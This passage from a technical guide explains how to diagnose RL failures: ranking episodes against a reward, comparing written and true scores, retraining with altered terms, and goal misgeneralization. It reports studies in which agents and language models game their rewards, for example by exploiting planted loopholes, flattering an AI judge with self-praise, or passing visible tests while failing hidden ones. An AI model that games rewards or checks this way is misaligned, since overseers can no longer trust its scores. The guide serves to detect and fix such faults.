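Other recent work plants reward faults for different purposes. *LocusRL* (2026) reversed the sign of a shaping reward in competitive games, which strongly changed what the agents learned. With its original sign, the shaping reward worked no better than rewarding only the final result. Reversing a term is a simple way to confirm that it affects training before deleting it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants loopholes in tasks given to language models, such as a hidden file containing the solution, so that a program can record with certainty whether a model used one. This measures how often a model exploits a loophole, but it doesn't provide a sound agent and a faulty one to compare.

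Planted faults can also test the diagnosis as a whole. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* proposes giving a coding agent a broken agent to repair and scoring the result as

(repaired − broken) / (sound − broken)

where each term is an agent's performance. If the broken agent scores 40, the repaired one 70 and the sound one 100, the repair scores 0.5. The planned faults include a step penalty that makes it pay to hover near small treasures, as well as faults outside the reward, such as a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high. The proposal has no results yet, but a tester could already use the same score to see whether a diagnosis leads to the right repair.

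## Testing whether the reward is at fault

After finding an avoidable failure, a tester can check the written reward without training an agent by calculating the returns of a few episodes and asking whether people would rank the episodes in the same order. Comparing the two scores of trained agents takes more work, and changing the reward and retraining takes the most.

### Ranking a few episodes

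*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and proposes eight checks for a reward function. One check compares an episode in which the car stays parked with one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. Knox and colleagues could calculate both returns for nine of the papers, and in seven of them the crash had the higher return.

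A reward can pass this check and still tolerate far too much risk. Suppose a completed drive returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A car that crashes on one drive in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which beats staying parked. The two options are equal when the chance p of completing a drive satisfies

0 = 10p − 50(1 − p)

which gives p = 5/6, or five completed drives for every crash. If each drive is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 55 km. By this measure, all nine rewards would accept more crashes than a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. The strictest would accept 2,000 times as many. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

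These checks reveal a bad reward, but they don't show that it caused a particular failure. In the example, a driver who always arrives still earns the most, so a perfect learner that can drive safely would do so. To diagnose a failure, it is most useful to compare the return from the agent's own failed episode with that from a success in the same scenario, which a planner can supply. Knox and colleagues suggest a similar comparison, in which the tester edits the bad episode as little as possible to remove the bad behaviour and then scores both versions. If the failure scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. If the success scores higher, the agent missed a better return under its own reward, and the tester should look for the cause in training or elsewhere.

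#### A bonus that makes circling pay

Suppose the designers add a small bonus for every step in which the car moves, to discourage it from staying parked. Episodes end after 100 steps, and a crash still carries a penalty of 50. The table shows the undiscounted returns for four episodes.

| Episode | People's ranking | No bonus | Bonus of 0.1 | Bonus of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives in 20 steps | 1 | 10 | 12 | 20 |
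| Stays parked | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Circles for 100 steps | 3 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Crashes after 10 steps | 4 | −50 | −49 | −45 |

For a bonus b, arriving earns 10 + 20b and circling earns 100b, so circling earns more when b exceeds 0.125. With a bonus of 0.5, circling earns 50 and arriving earns 20. The reward therefore explains the failure if the agent circles, but not if it crashes, because arriving would have earned 65 more than crashing.

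Knox and colleagues leave out discounting when they compare episodes, but a tester diagnosing a particular agent should also compare them using the discount factor the agent trained with. This can change which episode ranks higher here, as it did in the boat race. With a bonus of 0.5 and γ at 0.9, arriving has a discounted return of 5.74 and circling has 5.00. With γ at 0.99, arriving has 17.4 and circling has 31.7.

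#### Putting a number on the disagreement

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, summarise such comparisons in a single number, the trajectory alignment coefficient. (A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in an episode.) The formula is

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs of episodes that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number that tie only for the person. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. A value near −1 may simply result from a misplaced minus sign. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a test of the reward's sign among its minimum checks for a new program.

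Four episodes make six pairs. With a bonus of 0.5, the reward reverses two of them, so the coefficient is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. With a bonus of 0.1, it reverses only parking and circling, and the coefficient rises to 0.67. With no bonus, that pair ties under the reward, and the coefficient is 5/√(6 × 5) = 0.91.

The coefficient treats every reversed pair alike. A reward that swaps the two worst of four episodes scores 0.67, and so does one that swaps the two best, although only the second changes which episode ranks first. A tester should therefore check which pairs are reversed as well as the coefficient.

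Multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the coefficient unchanged. So does potential-based shaping, which assigns each state a value Φ and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an endless episode, these additions cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The returns of all episodes from the same start therefore shift by the same amount, which keeps the episodes in the same order.

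Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people by asking 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for a grid game about finding food and water. The practitioners saw 12 ranked episodes. Given only the reward functions, they chose the one that trained better agents 65 percent of the time. The coefficient raised this to 93 percent, and adding a plot of the two rankings raised it to 95 percent. But the researchers produced the "expert" ranking from the game's performance measure, so it lacked the mistakes and disagreements of real experts.

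In a later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners the harder task of setting the eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63 percent of the time when the practitioners had seen the coefficient and 20 percent when they had not. With five or six people in each group, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The practitioners who saw the coefficient still adjusted their weights an average of 44 times.

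The coefficient's reliability also depends on the number of comparisons. In the grid game, coefficients from 12 episodes closely matched those from 1,200. But *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) found that, with fewer than about 100 comparisons, the coefficient was only slightly better than chance at predicting which trained racing agents an AI judge would favour. Ranking 12 episodes produces 66 pairs, so the two results differ less than they seem to. People familiar with the racing game agreed with one another on only 78.5 percent of pairs, so a tester should get rankings from more than one person and give less weight to close comparisons.

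### Comparing the two scores as agents improve

Ranking covers only the episodes that someone thought to include. Training an agent can uncover others, and the tester can then compare the agent's return under the written reward with its score on the performance measure in each scenario. A single agent isn't enough, however, as Pan and colleagues showed in 2022 with the nine faulty rewards mentioned earlier.

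Their simulators covered motorway traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, the Atari game Riverraid and insulin treatment for diabetes. They sorted the faults into three types. Misweighting gives the right considerations the wrong relative importance. An ontological fault replaces the intended consideration with a different one, such as average speed instead of commuting time. A scope fault measures the right thing in too small an area or over too short a time.

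| Simulator | Fault in the written reward | Type | True reward fell? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the junction | Scope | Yes | Yes |
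| COVID | Health cost too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement counts too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces treatment cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

Only one of the four misweightings lowered the true reward, compared with three of the four ontological faults. The researchers chose these nine cases themselves, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

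Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Agents with larger networks tended to earn more written reward and less true reward. In four cases, the true reward dropped sharply at a certain size because the agent had switched to a different strategy. In the traffic simulator, it switched from merging to waiting on the slip road. In the COVID simulator, agents with larger networks imposed restrictions much earlier. This kept hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but the rules were strict when the public could see little illness. The omitted political cost would have penalised this.

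The diabetes agents changed more gradually. Larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, the extra insulin cost more than the visits it prevented.

The other sweeps varied what the agent could do, what it could observe and how long it trained:

- In the traffic simulator, the researchers rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. Finer steps left the written reward roughly constant but lowered the true reward.
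- In the COVID simulator, they tested more of the population for infection, which gave the agent better information. The written reward again stayed about the same, and the true reward fell slightly.
- In Riverraid, with too little weight on smooth movement, longer training first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one.

The Riverraid result conflicts with the table's "No" for the same fault, apparently because that entry reflects the sweep of network sizes. A reward can thus pass when the tester enlarges the network but fail when the training is extended. The traffic and COVID sweeps show that the true reward can fall without a rise in the written return, since the agent may find a worse way to earn the same amount.

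#### Why a weak agent can pass

Weak training can hide a bad reward, and so can limited ability. A car that cannot steer will never circle for the bonus. The exploit appears once a stronger agent can carry it out, and signs of it may not show up in earlier results.

A positive correlation between the written and true rewards can also be misleading. Pan and colleagues compared the two over 30 episodes for each agent. The correlation was positive in most cases, including some where stronger agents exploited the written reward. It was also higher for agents from the first 1 percent of training than for trained ones, so a tester who checks a reward on early agents will tend to overrate it.

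Later work on language models has found a similar threshold. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that, in a controlled environment, reward hacking appeared only in models that were above a certain size and could reason about what the automatic evaluator would accept. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that training on the visible reward in gridworlds raised that reward but did not improve the hidden safety score, and sometimes lowered it.

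More capable agents don't always do worse, though. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined those features. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but weaker models did worse on the hidden ones. One likely reason for the difference from the traffic simulator is that a sound program and one whose features work only separately can both pass all the visible tests. A stronger model therefore gains nothing by writing the second kind, and it is better able to write the first. In the traffic simulator, blocking the slip road scored higher than merging, so a stronger agent had a reason to do it.

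Even the strongest coding models had some gap between their visible and hidden scores, and longer searches did not reliably close it. A tester should therefore use agents of several strengths, including the strongest one that anyone plans to train on the reward.

#### How long to keep watching

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how long a known fault in the reward takes to show. They trained a small language model on scores from an AI judge and added a bonus of 0.5 when an answer had some irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They tested four such bonuses on each of two sets of tasks and tracked the score with and without the bonus.

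Reward hacking began at steps 68, 91, 116, 301, 460 and 478 in six of the eight runs and never appeared in the other two. A tester who stopped at step 60 would have passed all eight rewards, and one who stopped at step 400 would have passed four. The model found a bonus sooner when good answers already tended to have the rewarded feature. Self-praise was more common in poor answers at first, and the model took more than 450 steps to exploit it on both sets of tasks.

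The performance measure may level off instead of falling when hacking starts. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the true reward levelled off in two models when they began to cheat and fell in two others. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation increases, so a tester who stops before that point will see only improvement.

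#### When the scores mislead

Like the crash-only oracle described earlier, the performance measure may miss the same problems as the reward. Wang and colleagues used the same AI model to judge quality and to detect the feature that earned the bonus, so their "clean" score may have had its own biases.

Wang and colleagues also report a case where two tests gave opposite results. After training on instruction-following tasks with the self-praise bonus, the model scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares pairs of answers, the self-praising model scored higher, with 10.5 against 8.5. They suspect that the habits it had learned made the judge more likely to choose its answers. It helps to use a second measure that works differently and to have a person review some episodes.

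A gap between the scores can also come from noise. Suppose an agent is tested on 100 episodes at each of two checkpoints and succeeds in 80 at the first and 74 at the second. If its true success rate hasn't changed, chance produces a difference at least that large nearly a third of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore smoothed their scores and counted hacking as having started only once the gap had widened and the rewarded feature had become common among high-scoring answers. The starting point still depended on the thresholds, and for one bonus it ranged from step 301 to step 443.

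*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that the gap between the scores also depends on the reward's units and zero point. The tester should therefore watch how each score changes, not how far apart they are. When episodes vary in length, a constant added to every step's reward affects longer episodes more because they collect it more often, as the circling car did.

### Changing one term and retraining

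If the two scores diverge, the tester can look for the reward term responsible by changing a suspected term and retraining. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises changing one mechanism at a time and keeping the environment, seeds, evaluation and tuning budget fixed. Retraining should start from scratch, because an agent that already circles may never explore enough to learn that circling no longer earns reward.

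The tester should first write down how changing the reward should affect the agent's behavior. For the car with the movement bonus, circling should be worth more than arriving once the bonus exceeds 0.125. With a bonus of 0.05, arriving is worth 11 and circling 5, so a well-trained agent should arrive. With a bonus of 0.25, arriving is worth 15 and circling 25, so it should circle. If the car switches as predicted, the bonus is very probably the cause. If it circles in both cases, something else is wrong.

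The prediction should include what the agent will do in place of the original failure. Without the bonus, the car gets no positive reward until it reaches its destination. It may stop circling and stay parked, because it has never found the way there. That would show that the bonus contributed to the circling, but the car would still need better training.

Terms that reward a way of behaving instead of a result are good candidates for this test. Knox and colleagues found such terms in at least 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed. One term penalized changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. A missing term can also be at fault. If a reward for progress ignores the passengers' comfort, the car may accelerate violently, and the tester can add a comfort term to see whether the driving becomes smoother.

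In experiments by Wang and colleagues, adding a single term to the reward, a bonus for self-praise, left the model worse at health questions than it was before training. It scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. Bonuses for particular words and for a blessing gave 44.4 and 43.2. Each score after training comes from a single run, so the differences of a few points are much less certain than the 11-point drop from 47.4 to 36.1.

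Some edits to a reward can't show whether the reward is at fault. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) studied rewards built from logical clauses and checked each edit before relying on the comparison. Removing a clause may turn the whole formula into a constant, give the same formula as removing a different clause, or make no difference in the environment being tested. Even if an edit passes these checks, behaviour may change only because the learner happened to settle on a different policy. Training each version with several seeds makes it less likely that such a change will be mistaken for an effect of the edit.

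Verma used experiments of this kind to build a table that matches symptoms to missing reward terms and rates the evidence for each match. For the search agent described earlier, rising reward with falling accuracy pointed to a missing or weak requirement for correct answers, and the evidence was strong. Good accuracy that did not carry over to new questions pointed to a missing reward for matching the retrieved text, but the evidence was only moderate because training ran out of memory at step 618. The link between excessive searching and a missing search penalty was still a guess because Verma had paused that run.

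Such a table is a useful record for one project, but the symptoms it lists can have other causes. For instance, poor results on new questions can also come from too little variety in training.

### Relearning from a fixed reward

A reward learned from human feedback has no separate terms to remove. In a common method, people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour, and a neural network learns to give higher scores to the clips they favour. The agent trains on those scores while the network is still learning, and people then compare clips of the agent's new behaviour. The final reward may be flawed even if the final agent is good, because the agent also learned from earlier versions of the reward.

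McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested whether the reward was at fault by freezing the finished reward and training a new agent on it from scratch. They used simulated preferences based on a known true reward, so they could score the original and new agents exactly.

In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the researchers varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each. Training the original agents for longer made them better but made the new agents worse. With 8 million steps in total, nearly all the clips showed good running, while 1 million steps gave a wider mix. The researchers suspect that the reward learned from the good clips gave little guidance to a new agent that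 could not yet run.

The second environment was a grid with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The original agents seldom entered the outer room, so the learned reward there was mostly guesswork and sometimes falsely high. Some new agents headed for those false rewards and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward networks shrank the false peaks, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original. The original agents performed about the same with one network or five, so testing them alone would not have revealed the problem.

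The grid gives clearer evidence of a wrong reward than HalfCheetah does. On the grid, McKinney and colleagues calculated the new policy directly from the learned reward, which rules out poor training. In HalfCheetah, the new agents had to learn by trial and error, so they may have failed because the reward was hard to learn from, even if the policy that best maximises it would run well. To distinguish a wrong reward from poor training, a tester can score both the original and new agents with the frozen reward. If the new agent scores at least as high as the original but performs worse at the task, the reward is wrong. If it scores much lower, it has not learned to maximise the reward, and the relearning test has not yet shown whether the reward is sound.

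## Testing whether more training would cure the failure

An agent that earns much less than the best known return under its own reward may have taken too few steps to finish learning, explored too little to find the reward it is missing, or practised in too few kinds of situation to cope with a new one. A longer run mainly helps with the first problem, so each of the three needs its own test.

| Shortage | What the tester changes | What stays fixed | Result that points to this shortage |
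|---|---|---|---|
| Too few steps | Continues the run | Reward, exploration, situations | The written return keeps rising and the failures disappear |
| Too little exploration | Makes the agent explore more, or starts some episodes near the missed reward | Reward, number of steps | The agent finds a higher return and then reaches it from its normal start |
| Too few kinds of situation | Adds new kinds of situation | Reward, number of steps | The agent improves in situations that are in neither training set |

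Without retraining the agent, the tester can run it in the situations it practised and compare its return under the written reward function with the best known return there. If the agent falls short, it probably needed more training steps or more exploration. If it does well there but fails elsewhere, its training probably lacked variety, as with the gridworld agents that had practised crossing the lava with the bridge in only one position.

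### Extending the run

To test whether an agent has had too few training steps, the tester continues training with several seeds and changes nothing else. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, can make this test misleading. Many developers lower it steadily to zero over each run, as Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) did in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. An agent trained that way stops changing at the end of the schedule, even if it has more to learn. To extend such a run fairly, the tester has to start again with a longer schedule.

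*When LLM Reward Design Fails* compared agents trained for longer on the original reward with new agents trained on a reward that a language model had revised after short trial runs. The test environments included Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and two grid worlds, DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor, where the agent must find a key and open a door to reach its goal.

| Task | Original reward, standard run | Original reward, longer run | Revised reward |
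|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (return) | 453 | 882 | 472 to 525 |
| DoorKey-8×8 (success rate) | 2.3% | 4.7% | 97.6% |
| KeyCorridor (success rate) | 11.7% | 12.9% | 86.7% |

The longer run added 600 episodes to the original 1,000 in Hopper and 1,500 to the original 3,000 in the other tasks. The extra training nearly doubled the return in Hopper, so the agent there had not been trained enough. The two figures for the revised reward come from two versions of the revision method.

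The Hopper comparison puts the revised rewards at a slight disadvantage. The trial runs used up to 600 episodes, but the final agents started from scratch and trained for only 1,000. Training an agent on a revised reward for 1,600 episodes might also have raised its return, but nobody tested this. When both kinds of agent trained for 1,000 episodes, however, the revised rewards gained at most 72 points, and results for the same method typically varied by more than 100 points between seeds.

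In DoorKey-8×8, 50% more training made almost no difference. The original reward was sound but sparse, because the agent received it only for reaching the goal, which it hardly ever did. The revised reward made up for too little exploration by rewarding intermediate steps such as picking up the key.

Extending the run also did not improve results with the language model's first attempt at a DoorKey-8×8 reward. The agent succeeded 58.3 percent of the time after the standard run and 57.9 percent after the longer one. In KeyCorridor, success rose from 31.2 to 54.8 percent with the longer run. Success there varied so much between seeds that some of the gain may be chance, and a tester would need more runs before concluding that the agent had trained for too few steps.

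### Why a flat curve does not mean training is complete

A learning curve plots an agent's return against the amount of training. The curve can flatten before the agent has learned all it can, because an agent learns only from what it tries. The *Q-Learning Lab* agent with a pit reward of +5, for example, settled for the pit because it had almost no experience of the goal.

The boat race shows why extra training steps may not help. Suppose the prize at the finish line is 50, but the boat has settled into circling in its lagoon. To reach the finish from there, it has to make five particular moves in a row, none of which it currently prefers. If it picks one of four moves at random on 10 percent of its steps, it makes each of the five with probability 0.1/4 = 0.025. The chance of making all five is 0.025⁵, or about one in 100 million. Even with ten times as much training, it would be very unlikely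 to reach the finish. Picking at random on 40 percent of steps would raise the chance to one in 100,000.

Starting some episodes one step from the finish is more direct, since the boat collects the prize of 50 almost at once. After training, the tester turns off the random moves and runs the boat from its normal start. If it now finishes, it had explored too little. If it has collected the prize many times and still circles, the tester should recheck the reward. With the original prize of 10, for example, circling was worth more than finishing, so practice at finishing would not have stopped the circling.

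Another way to increase exploration is to pay the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Because the bonus changes the reward during training, the tester should score the agent on the original reward alone. The size of the bonus also matters. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* tried three sizes on two DoorKey grids:

| Bonus coefficient | DoorKey-5×5 | DoorKey-8×8 |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 99.8% | 2.3% |
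| 0.01 | 100.0% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

On the small grid, the agent did not need exploration bonuses, and the larger ones ruined its performance. On the large grid, none of the three bonuses helped, although agents trained with a handwritten reward that gave credit for intermediate steps solved the task in every run. One failed attempt to increase exploration is therefore weak evidence that the agent had explored enough.

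#### More attempts at each problem

A language model explores by writing several answers to the same problem. If it has a 0.5 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of getting at least one correct answer is 7.7 percent with 16 attempts (1 − 0.995¹⁶) and 92 percent with 512.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, tested this on a small model that had levelled off after 3,000 training steps with 16 attempts per problem. They continued its training in two ways, with these scores:

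| Training | Extra hours | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 attempts per problem | 56 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 attempts per problem | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 attempts per problem | 98 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 attempts per problem | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

After 134 hours with 16 attempts, the model had generated 10.4 million answers, and its mathematics and puzzle scores had begun to fall. After 98 hours with 512 attempts, it had generated 11.2 million answers and scored higher on all three tests. The plateau therefore came partly from how the model explored. The gains were only one or two points, though, and Liu and colleagues also raised the learning rate to suit the larger batches, so exploration may not account for all of the difference.

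#### One source of reward can hide another

An agent may also leave part of a task unlearned because it has found an easier source of reward. Zheng and colleagues saw this in Craftax, a game of exploration and survival. Their agents first learned to fight enemies and seldom entered the dungeon, which is harder to reach. With more training they learned to enter it but largely gave up fighting, although fighting still earned reward. The researchers connect this to ray interference, in which learning from one source of reward suppresses learning from another.

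The total return can hide an agent's switch from one source of reward to another, because a gain from one may cancel a loss from the other. Plotting each source separately would show whether the agent has stopped learning and which rewards it hasn't found yet.

### Adding kinds of situation

To test whether the training situations lacked variety, the tester trains one agent on the old situations and another on a wider set, with the same reward and number of steps. The tester then compares both agents on situations that appeared in neither set. The second agent gets less practice on each situation, so it may do worse on the old ones at first. If it does, the tester has reason to train both agents longer and compare them again.

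Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, ran this test on language models. They wrote programs that each generate one kind of problem, such as sorting a list or filling in a Sudoku grid, and check the answers. They trained each of four models separately on 1, 4, 16 and 256 kinds of problem, under otherwise identical conditions. All four did better on 2,500 test problems of 50 other kinds as the number of training kinds grew. A single program can generate endless problems, so the models trained on one kind lacked variety rather than examples.

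Training can also stall because the problems are too easy or too hard. When Zeng and colleagues trained a model only on very short lists, it learned to sort them all and then stopped improving. The model learns from differences in reward between several answers to the same problem, so it has nothing to learn from when every answer is right or every answer is wrong. A tester who sees a flat curve should check how many problems still produce a mixture of right and wrong answers. The model needs harder problems if nearly all the answers are right, and more attempts or easier starting problems if nearly all are wrong.

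Zeng and colleagues also took the same levelled-off model that Liu's team had used and trained it on all 400 of their kinds of problem, raising the difficulty as the model improved. Its average score on six tests rose by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor working for an hour). Continuing the original training added 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU-hours. Because variety and difficulty changed together, the result does not show how much each contributed, but it confirms that the model could still learn from suitable training problems.

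### Comparing several rewards and several seeds

A tester with several candidate rewards may want to know whether the choice of reward affects results more than the random seed does. To find out, the tester can use a crossed design, which means training one agent for each combination of reward and seed. The tester then divides the variation in the agents' results into a part due to the reward, a part due to the seed and a remainder.

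Suppose two rewards and two seeds give these success rates:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 90% | 96% | 93% |
| Reward 2 | 12% | 10% | 11% |

The rewards' averages are 82 points apart, while the seeds' averages, 51 and 53, are only 2 points apart. The standard estimate of the variance due to the reward is

variance due to reward = (MS_reward − MS_error) / number of seeds

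MS stands for mean square, a measure of spread. MS_reward reflects the spread between the rewards' averages, and MS_error reflects the variation that neither the reward nor the seed explains on its own. MS_reward is 6,724 and MS_error is 16, so the variance due to the reward is 3,354. The same calculation for the seeds gives −6, which counts as zero. The remaining variance is 16, so the reward's share of the total is 3,354 / 3,370, or 99.5 percent.

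*When LLM Reward Design Fails* used 25 agents per task, one for each combination of five seeds and five rewards written by a language model. Brackets show 95 percent intervals.

| Task | Share due to reward | Share due to seed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% (66–100) | 0% (0–13) | 4% (0–26) |
| KeyCorridor | 50% (0–90) | 0% (0–51) | 50% (6–94) |
| Hopper | 7% (0–63) | 30% (0–81) | 63% (13–93) |

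In DoorKey-8×8, a developer with a failing agent would do better to try another reward than another seed. In Hopper, changing the reward would probably make less difference, though the interval is so wide that the reward could account for more than half of the variation. The large remaining variation includes cases where a reward works with some seeds but not others. The design has only one agent for each combination of reward and seed, so it cannot separate these cases from other random variation.

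The split also depends on which rewards the tester includes. For example, five equally bad rewards would produce a reward share near zero. The design also does not vary the length of training, so a low reward share is not evidence that a longer run would help. In Hopper, that evidence comes from the 600 extra episodes.

### Predicting where a run will level off

Extending a language model's training can cost thousands of GPU-hours, so it helps to predict the result first. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted this curve to models learning to solve mathematics problems:

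R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of correct answers after an amount of compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the amount of compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The fitted ceiling helps show whether the agent needs more training or a different recipe, meaning the combination of model, data, algorithm and settings. If the score is far below the ceiling, more steps should help. If the score is already close to the ceiling and the ceiling is too low, more steps will achieve little and something in the recipe has to change.

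Khatri and colleagues tested the model every 100 training steps on 1,000 problems held out from training, generating 16 answers to each. They fitted A, B and C_mid to the scores, leaving out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when scores often follow a different pattern. In their longest run, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours had a ceiling of 0.645. They then continued training to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the scores closely followed the predicted curve. A power law, the type of curve usually fitted to earlier stages of language-model training, gave a ceiling of 1.0 from the same data, which would mean the model eventually solves every problem. Three runs of a smaller experiment suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 on the ceiling.

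A low ceiling can have causes other than a wrong reward. In one comparison, Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 just by calculating the network's final layer with greater numerical precision. Allowing the model to write longer answers slowed its progress at first but raised the ceiling, so a comparison of short runs would have wrongly favoured shorter answers. Their test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so a score near the ceiling doesn't show that the model can handle other kinds of problem.

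#### When the ceiling is uncertain

Researchers publishing in 2026 are more cautious about estimating a ceiling early. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained language models on chess puzzles and concluded that nobody can identify the ceiling reliably until a run has begun to level off. They fitted a simpler curve, in which every tenfold increase in computing adds the same amount to the score. That curve has no ceiling, so it is useful only for short-range predictions.

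*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both curves to the same kind of data, and both matched it almost perfectly, so a close fit cannot show that a ceiling exists. In mathematics, predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute already used. They were less reliable in coding and planning. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) points out that a later rise in score may reflect a higher ceiling, a faster approach to the same ceiling, or a change in how the score is measured.

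The effect of more training is also difficult to predict for agents in games, because their average return may not rise smoothly. In Craftax, Zheng and colleagues found that a line fitted to the average return predicted it very poorly at ten times the computing. They did better with an Elo score, a rating like those used in chess, which they based on which of two agents earned more in the same test environment. Its predictions of the agents' win rate were off by about 6 percentage points at ten times the computing and about 11 at a hundred times. But an Elo score only ranks agents against one another, so it doesn't measure how close any of them is to the best possible return.

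### Deciding whether to extend a run

Suppose a developer is training two coding models with different recipes and needs one of them to pass 55 percent of its tests. Both started at 20 percent and have used 10,000 GPU-hours. The developer fits the saturating curve to each.

| GPU-hours | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 37.5% | 31.9% |
| 5,000 | 43.9% | 39.2% |
| 10,000 (now) | 47.5% | 47.8% |
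| 20,000 (predicted) | 49.1% | 55.7% |
| Fitted ceiling | 50% | 70% |

The two models now have almost the same score, but Model 1 gained 6.4 points the first time its training compute doubled and only 3.6 the second time. Even with a margin of 2 points, its ceiling is below the target. The developer should stop that run and test whether it had too little exploration or variety, or look for another limit in the training recipe.

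Model 2 gained 7.3 points and then 8.6, with no sign of levelling off, so its estimated ceiling of 70 percent is little more than a guess. The decision to extend the run doesn't depend on that ceiling. If the next doubling adds another 8.6 points, the model will reach 56.4 percent, close to the 55.7 percent that the saturating curve predicts. Extending the run to 20,000 GPU-hours is therefore reasonable, although the margin over the target is small. If the score is still near 50 percent at 15,000 GPU-hours, where the curve predicts 52.6 percent, the developer should refit the curve before continuing.

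These predictions concern only the written reward, here the share of visible tests passed. A rising written return shows that optimisation is continuing, but the goal may still be wrong. Suppose Model 2's score on hidden tests fell from 36 to 31 percent while its visible score rose from 39.2 to 47.8. The developer should then stop this run too and check the reward, because another 10,000 GPU-hours would probably make the model better at passing the visible tests and worse at writing programs that work.

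## Other causes that look like a bad reward or too little training

An agent can fail a new scenario even when its reward is well specified and it has trained for a long time. It may have learned a different goal that happened to match the reward throughout training. The fault may also be in a sensor, a motor, the simulator, or the signal that ends an episode. A tester who considers only the reward and the amount of training will wrongly blame one of them for these failures.

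### The coin that moved

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of an agent competently pursuing the wrong goal after training on a correct reward. One demonstration used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the episode. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels and learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it and continued to the end of the level.

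Because only the coin has moved, the test separates the agent's skill at getting through a level from the goal it uses that skill for. The last row of the table is a hypothetical variant for comparison.

| What the agent does after the coin moves | Written return | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the coin | 10 | It learned the intended goal |
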